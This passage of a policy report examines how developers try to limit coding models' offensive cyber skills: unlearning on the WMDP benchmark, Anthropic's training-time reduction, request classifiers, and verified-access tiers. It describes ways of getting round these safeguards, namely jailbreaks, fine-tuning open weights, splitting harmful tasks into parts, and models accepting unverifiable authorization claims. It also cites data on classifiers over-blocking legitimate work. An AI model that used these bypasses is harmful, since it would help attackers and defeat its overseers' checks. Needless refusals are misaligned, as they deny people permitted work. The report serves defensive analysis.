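A developer can also give the model offensive tasks and reward it for declining them or doing them badly. This changes how the model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Refusal training is the usual form, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that attackers can bypass it with specially constructed prompts.

Rewarding a model for failing at offensive tasks is meant to remove the skill itself, but it is risky for a coding model. The engineer and the intruder who investigate the freight portal's crash do the same work until they find the missing length check. If training punishes the model for finding this flaw in an exploit task, the model may also become worse at finding it in a code review. The developer could instead reward good work until the model finds the cause of the crash, and penalize only the later steps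 toward code execution. This would preserve most debugging skills, but people who build browser defenses also need some of those later steps.

### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

In March 2024, Li and colleagues published a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from a model. The test, WMDP (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, so that publishing them wouldn't help an attacker much. Those on cybersecurity span the stages of an attack, from researching a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. They include reading source code and machine code, some very simple exploits, and the uses of common hacking tools.

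The unlearning method needs a "forget" set of text about the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of harmless text. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads:

1. The researchers give the original model two short prompts, one describing it as a novice at a subject such as penetration testing and the other as an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction that represents not knowing the subject.
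2. They train a copy of the model on the forget set. The forget loss is the squared distance between the copy's activations and a target, which is the original activations shifted in the novice direction.
3. They train the same copy on the retain set. The retain loss is the squared distance between the copy's activations and the original ones, so it penalizes any change.

Training then minimizes a weighted sum:

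total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge but makes the forgetting weaker. Li and colleagues adjusted only three neighboring layers of the model, which saved memory. They first called the method CUT. Much subsequent research builds on the later version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) explains that RMU also uses forget and retain sets and a loss on the model's internal activations. RMU pushes these activations in a random direction instead of the novice direction used in CUT.

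The table gives the results for CUT on two open models, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9% | 24.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 45.8% | 29.2% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. Of its score above 25%, Zephyr-7B lost all on the cybersecurity questions and 4.5% on MMLU, while Yi-34B lost 80% and 8%. The researchers removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, so removing the biology may have caused part of the MMLU loss.

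These results were far better than those of the older methods Li and colleagues tried. One of those, LLMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 13.3 points and its cybersecurity score by only 4.7.

But MMLU isn't a coding test, and the researchers didn't report whether the altered models could still write or repair programs. The closest evidence is mixed. Zephyr-7B kept its score on MMLU's college computer science questions but lost much of its score on the computer security questions. The lost knowledge included introductory material that any programmer might need.

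The retain set may explain some of this, because it was Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also prepared harmless text about security, but the method worked better without it, since similar text tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) traces the problem to activations that can carry both wanted and unwanted knowledge, and proposes a more selective version of RMU. In a coding model, knowledge of attacks and knowledge of engineering are likely to overlap especially heavily.

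### Whether removed knowledge returns

Li and colleagues tried in two ways to recover what their models had lost. They trained a linear probe, a simple program, to read the answers from the models' activations, but it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, they ran the search on only one question from each subject.

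Neither test allowed the attacker to train the model further. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do that, and safeguards are much less effective against it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, safeguards added after pretraining have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material. A probe's failure to find knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

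The filtered models lasted far longer, substantially resisting up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats. This is probably because unlearning mostly disrupts access to knowledge still in the model, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject from scratch.

That attacker taught the model with text, which is the natural way to restore facts, but exploit writing can also be taught by practice. An attacker with enough computing power could give an open-weight model thousands of exploit tasks and reward its successes, without any of the deleted documents. The biology experiment doesn't test resistance to this kind of training.

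A developer that keeps its model on its own servers is in a stronger position because it decides who may train the model further. For this situation, Li and colleagues suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune a model and then run unlearning before deploying the customized version.

### The attempted reduction in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial coding model, in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities. The Decoder made a stronger claim, reporting that Anthropic was deliberately throttling these capabilities.

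The next table compares the model with its predecessor. The score on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects, comes from Noqta's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 with Record 64.3% SWE-bench Pro Score* (2026). The CursorBench result comes from Anthropic's announcement, and most of the cyber scores come from its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
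|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench (coding) | 58% | 70% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 100% | 96% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Coding improved by about a fifth on both tests, while the cyber results were mixed. The fall on Cybench was only one or two of 35 challenges, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* lists both models at 96%. The CyberGym scores differ by about 11 of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Full Firefox exploits rose from two to three in 250 trials.

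The only large change was that Opus 4.7 gained partial control in Firefox about twice as often as Opus 4.6. In a later system card, Anthropic puts Opus 4.7's figure at 35.2%, still well above Opus 4.6's. However, Opus 4.6 completed more steps than Opus 4.7 on AISI's simulated company network.

Anthropic describes the two models' cyber abilities as roughly similar and says it expected this because it had tried to reduce them. That is plausible, since a better coding model would normally have become a better hacker too. Opus 4.8, the next model in the series, partly fits this explanation. It also had no deliberate cyber training, yet it produced full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of trials and demonstrated just over five of ExploitBench's 16 abilities on average, up from about three and a half for Opus 4.7. But it was no better than Opus 4.7 on the OSS-Fuzz test. The pattern could also be ordinary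 variation between releases.

Small changes in testing can hide an effect of this size. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, then raised the figure to 73.8% after adjusting its test settings to draw out more of the model's ability. Opus 4.7 would have seemed to improve by 6.5 points if compared with the original figure.

The separability ratio can't be calculated from these scores, because they show no coding loss. The proper comparison is with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained identically except for the reduction, and Anthropic published no scores for such a copy. If the copy had scored 78% on CyberGym and 65% on SWE-bench Pro, the reduction would have removed 6.3% of the cyber score and 1.1% of the coding score, for a ratio of about 6. If the copy had instead scored 70% on SWE-bench Pro, the coding loss would be 8.1% and the ratio 0.8, so the reduction would have hurt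 coding more than hacking. The table is consistent with both cases.

Anthropic also didn't disclose how it attempted the reduction, at what stage of training, or which skills it targeted. The attempt probably didn't much affect Opus 4.7's ability to find vulnerabilities, since CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, found that the model caught over 10% more bugs than before, including some of the hardest to detect.

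General improvements can also make up for offensive skills removed during training. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, reported that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on its test of reading screens, compared with 54.5% for Opus 4.6. This improvement in vision let the company use the model for a class of work that it previously could not.

### Facts and techniques

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* describes WMDP as a test of whether a model can forget factual knowledge in a particular field. One such fact is how a particular virus behaves in one kind of cell. Somebody learned it from an experiment, and a model that has lost it can't recover it by reasoning. It has to look it up or have someone repeat the experiment.

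A technique for exploiting software is different because it can be worked out from the program itself, which is usually available. A model that reasons well about code but has never read about exploits could still study the freight portal's source code, notice that the portal doesn't check the length given in each shipment record, and run the portal to see what a false length does. A developer can't remove that reasoning without ruining the model for programmers.

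Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts it has learned. With software, a low score is at least as likely to mislead. A model could score 25%, which is chance level, because it has lost the name of every hacking tool, and still be able to build its own.

A user can also supply the missing material. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This weakness is worse in a coding model, whose customers expect it to read unfamiliar technical documents and apply them immediately. Not knowing which document to provide may stop a novice using a chatbot, but it is less of an obstacle for an agent that can search the web.

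Facts and techniques are not entirely separate. Some offensive work depends on arbitrary details, such as how an undocumented product stores its passwords, that can't be deduced without access to the product. A model developer could remove such details with little harm to the model's coding ability, but they are also the easiest for an attacker to look up.

### What a model could rebuild

Exploit construction is probably the easiest offensive skill for a strong model to rebuild. The model has the code and a debugger and can quickly check whether each attempt worked, so it can replace a removed method by trial and error. Mythos Preview's V8 exploits suggest that the strongest models already work out some techniques on their own, so removing known techniques would hurt weaker models more.

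Removing offensive skills from a strong model would mainly add cost, because the model would need more attempts to reach the same result. That might discourage criminals with small budgets. But an attacker who has paid once for the model to rediscover a skill can save its notes and paste them into every later session. Engineers who defend browsers and operating systems would also pay more for their legitimate work.

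Evasion is harder to rebuild by reasoning because it depends on what a company's monitoring will flag, which is a fact about somebody else's system. In this respect, evasion is more like biology than exploit writing is. An attacker can learn some of what will be flagged by reading published detection rules, or by buying the same security product and testing against it in private, but neither method shows how alert the company's staff are.

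Filtering may still be a poor way to remove evasion skills, since programmers need much of the relevant text and would lose less if the developer withheld practice instead. None of the tests in the table scored whether Opus 4.7 avoided detection, so they can't show whether Anthropic's reduction affected this skill.

Filtering would remove even less knowledge of persistence, because operating system manuals describe most of the methods in detail. A model trained on those manuals but no hacking guides could still list the ways to make a program start again after a restart.

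Removing operational tradecraft from a model would have almost no effect on its ordinary coding, because programmers rarely have to hide who they are. It would also achieve little when an experienced operator directs the attack, since that person can tell the model in a few sentences which company to target, what hours to work and when to leave. Removal would matter more for a novice who relies on the model for those decisions, or for a model working alone. Even then, a model that plans well could recover some of the missing judgment from published investigations, which describe the mistakes that got earlier intruders caught.

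## Blocking offensive uses of skills a model keeps

Removing a skill during training takes it away from every user, including the engineers who need it. A developer can instead leave the skill in the model and restrict its use. Anthropic sells its strongest models this way. Everyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted customers can directly use Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards.

### How the checks work

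For Opus 5, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's activations during a conversation. This adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Running a second language model on all traffic would take far more computation, so it examines only the conversations the probe flags. Anthropic then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

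Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and then on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those could enable large-scale abuse.

A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer, because Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 by default, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, which may stop a plainly criminal request.

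The developer also has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifiers block it. Suppose attackers send 100 of every 10,000 security requests. A strict setting might block 99 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, while a looser setting might block 90 harmful requests and 150 legitimate ones. The strict setting would stop nine more harmful requests but also block 850 more legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, than for earlier models.

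### Anthropic's lines, skill by skill

Anthropic's framework for Fable 5 sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual use is everyday work for both penetration testers and intruders. Low-risk dual use is mostly defensive, but Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of it as part of a safety margin. The classifiers aren't meant to block benign use, such as debugging.

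The table shows where the skills in this report fall, and what Opus 5 does by default for an ordinary user.

| Skill | Category in the framework | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging and fixing known flaws | Benign | Allows |
| Network and cloud administration | Benign | Allows |
| Reverse engineering malware | Benign | Allows |
| Finding flaws in source code | Low or high risk, depending on how hard the flaw is to find | Allows |
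| Finding flaws in compiled binaries | No separate entry | Blocks |
| Writing exploits | High-risk dual use | Blocks |
| Penetration testing, lateral movement and persistence | High-risk dual use | Blocks |
| Evasion, command and control, and taking stolen data out | Prohibited | Blocks |

These lines roughly follow the demand test. Opus 5 allows most of what ordinary software companies pay for and blocks most of what only security specialists need. However, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion and data exfiltration, which fall in the strictest category. It says it prohibits them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

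Under the framework, Anthropic aimed to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. This rule was hard to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. With Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic switched to a simpler rule based on the type of code, and it extended that rule to Fable 5.1 in September.

### Source code and compiled binaries

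Under that rule, anyone may ask the model to find flaws in source code, but not in a compiled binary. Anthropic argues that finding bugs in source code is a core part of developing software safely, while searching binaries for them is more often an offensive technique, used by attackers who lack the source. It acknowledges that the rule also blocks some people who have innocent reasons to search a binary.

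Under the rule, access to source code counts as a sign of honest purpose. This is a fairly good sign for private software, because few people outside the company have the code, but it is no sign for open-source software, which attackers can download as easily as maintainers can. FFmpeg and FreeBSD, in which Mythos Preview found old and serious flaws, are both open source. An attacker could use Opus 5 to look for more flaws like those, and only the block on exploit writing would keep the model from helping to exploit them.

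The rule also stops some legitimate work. If the freight portal's maker supplies only a binary, the freight company can't have Opus 5 check the product before installing it, even though the company would suffer most from a break-in. A business that has lost the source code of an old program has the same problem. OpenAI allows this kind of work for verified defenders. TestingCatalog reports that its model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber, helps analysts inspect compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code.

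Blocking affects malware analysts less, since Anthropic counts their reverse engineering as benign. But searching binaries for flaws is much the same work, so the classifiers have to distinguish the two by what the user wants to know.

Mowshowitz points out that the rule favors companies that release only binaries. Attackers can't use Opus 5 to search those companies' products, while the companies can use it on their own source code. Customers gain only if the companies do so, because independent researchers can't use the model to check the products either.

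The rule is defensible as a rough guide to demand, but it doesn't mark a boundary between two different abilities.

### When a request reveals its purpose

A request for ransomware, or for a way to wipe the logs after a break-in, makes its purpose clear. A classifier can judge such requests from the text alone, so rules about what to block are easiest to write for offense-specific skills.

With shared skills, honest and hostile users can send the same request. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who plans to fix the flaws or from an attacker who plans to use them. Even a better classifier can't tell identical requests apart, so the developer has to answer both or neither unless it knows something about the user.

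Exploit writing and lateral movement are clearly offensive, but red teams do both with the system owner's permission. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. The text of a request can't prove either, since anyone can claim to have permission. Models may also accept such claims too readily. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

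A classifier usually gets more information from a long conversation than from a single request, but a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

### How often the classifiers intervene

Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Its results on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design, are consistent with that. Anthropic reports how often each model's classifiers stepped in:

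| Model | Model calls flagged | Trials affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |

The share of affected trials fell by 85% and the share of flagged calls by 88%. Given the subjects, most of these flags were probably false alarms. They also hurt performance, because flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% on the test when run alone. The classifiers may therefore explain some of the difference between Fable 5's score of 33.7% and Opus 5's score of 44.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol never set off a classifier on the same test, which suggests that false alarms on this kind of work are avoidable. This result doesn't show how many harmful requests OpenAI's safeguards miss.

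Anthropic also tested the classifiers on real requests to find vulnerabilities. Opus 5 blocked far fewer requests involving source code than Fable 5 did, but only slightly fewer involving binaries. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the two blocked nearly the same share. Most of the drop in interventions therefore seems to come from allowing more honest work rather than more attacks.

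Blocking can reduce offensive performance much more than the attempts to do so in training. The classifiers were triggered on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. On ExploitBench, that would mean Fable 5.1 achieves code execution in about 2 of 410 runs, compared with 222 for Mythos 5.1, a relative loss of 99%. Even if false alarms lowered Fable 5.1's coding score by a hypothetical one-tenth, the separability ratio would be about 10.

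That ratio holds only for users who don't get around the classifiers. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, gives access to a skill that is still fully intact. Anthropic had outside testers try to complete a set of harmful tasks with Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker run by Gray Swan also completed none after 150 attempts at each. These are good results, but a criminal group or a state could spend far more than 100 hours, and Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

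### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has set a similar limit on public use. At launch, GPT-6 Astra could do defensive work such as secure code review but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

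OpenAI gives verified defenders access to less-restricted models through its Daybreak program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the program's two tiers as of August. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which members can use to confirm that exploits work and to do more advanced research. In testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, including building exploit chains and bypassing logins.

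Both companies let the public use their models to review source code but check who the user is before helping with exploits. Their agreement is some evidence that this is the most practical way to separate public uses from restricted ones, though both could be making the same mistake.

### What blocking costs defenders

Many defenders have run into high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios. In February 2026, Anthropic said it might start blocking suspicious traffic in real time and warned that this would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work, SC Media reported.

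The developers' main reply is that defenders can apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, confirming suspected flaws | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
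| Specialized Access | Attacking critical infrastructure with permission, research on the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The list doesn't include evasion, which the earlier framework classed as prohibited. In July, Anthropic didn't let customers unlock prohibited uses through the program's ordinary application. The current list isn't exhaustive, so evasion may still be prohibited, but a red team can hardly imitate a real attacker without some of it.

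Verification works well for an established security company that applies in advance, but less well in an emergency. Hugging Face's investigators ran into the safeguards on commercial models while analyzing the break-in by OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz, relying on other people's reports, blames Hugging Face for using the ordinary version of Claude instead of getting an exemption. That is a reasonable criticism of a large AI company, but most organizations don't expect to need an exemption. If they apply only after discovering an intruder, the wait gives the intruder more time, even if a decision takes only two days.

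Getting access is also harder for small operators. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. A testing firm with neither an accepted accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Firms need separate approval to use Claude on behalf of clients. Claude may still refuse some permitted work, even for approved users.

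A criminal who stole an account with Red Team Access would get a model that writes exploits, so Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and login methods that resist phishing. But verification doesn't help a physicist whose simulation code sets off a false alarm, because someone who isn't doing security work has no reason to apply.

Another approach is to give defenders the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when users can prompt a model directly, and much lower when they can receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Its Claude Security product uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask that model for an exploit. This suits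 a company that wants safer software but is of little use to a red team, whose job is to carry out the attack.

### The limit set by open-weight models

A developer can block requests only when it runs the model itself. Users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. For example, it found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run, and that AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

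If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Jaeho Lee obtained Firefox exploits from GLM 5.3, which shows that open models can now do some serious exploitation, but that work didn't compare them with Mythos Preview on the same tests.

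Blocking a model such as Opus 5 from writing exploits hinders an attacker only to the extent that the model is better than the best one the attacker can download. The block can still give defenders several months to fix flaws before downloadable models catch up, and it may stop attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been rated serious, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero.
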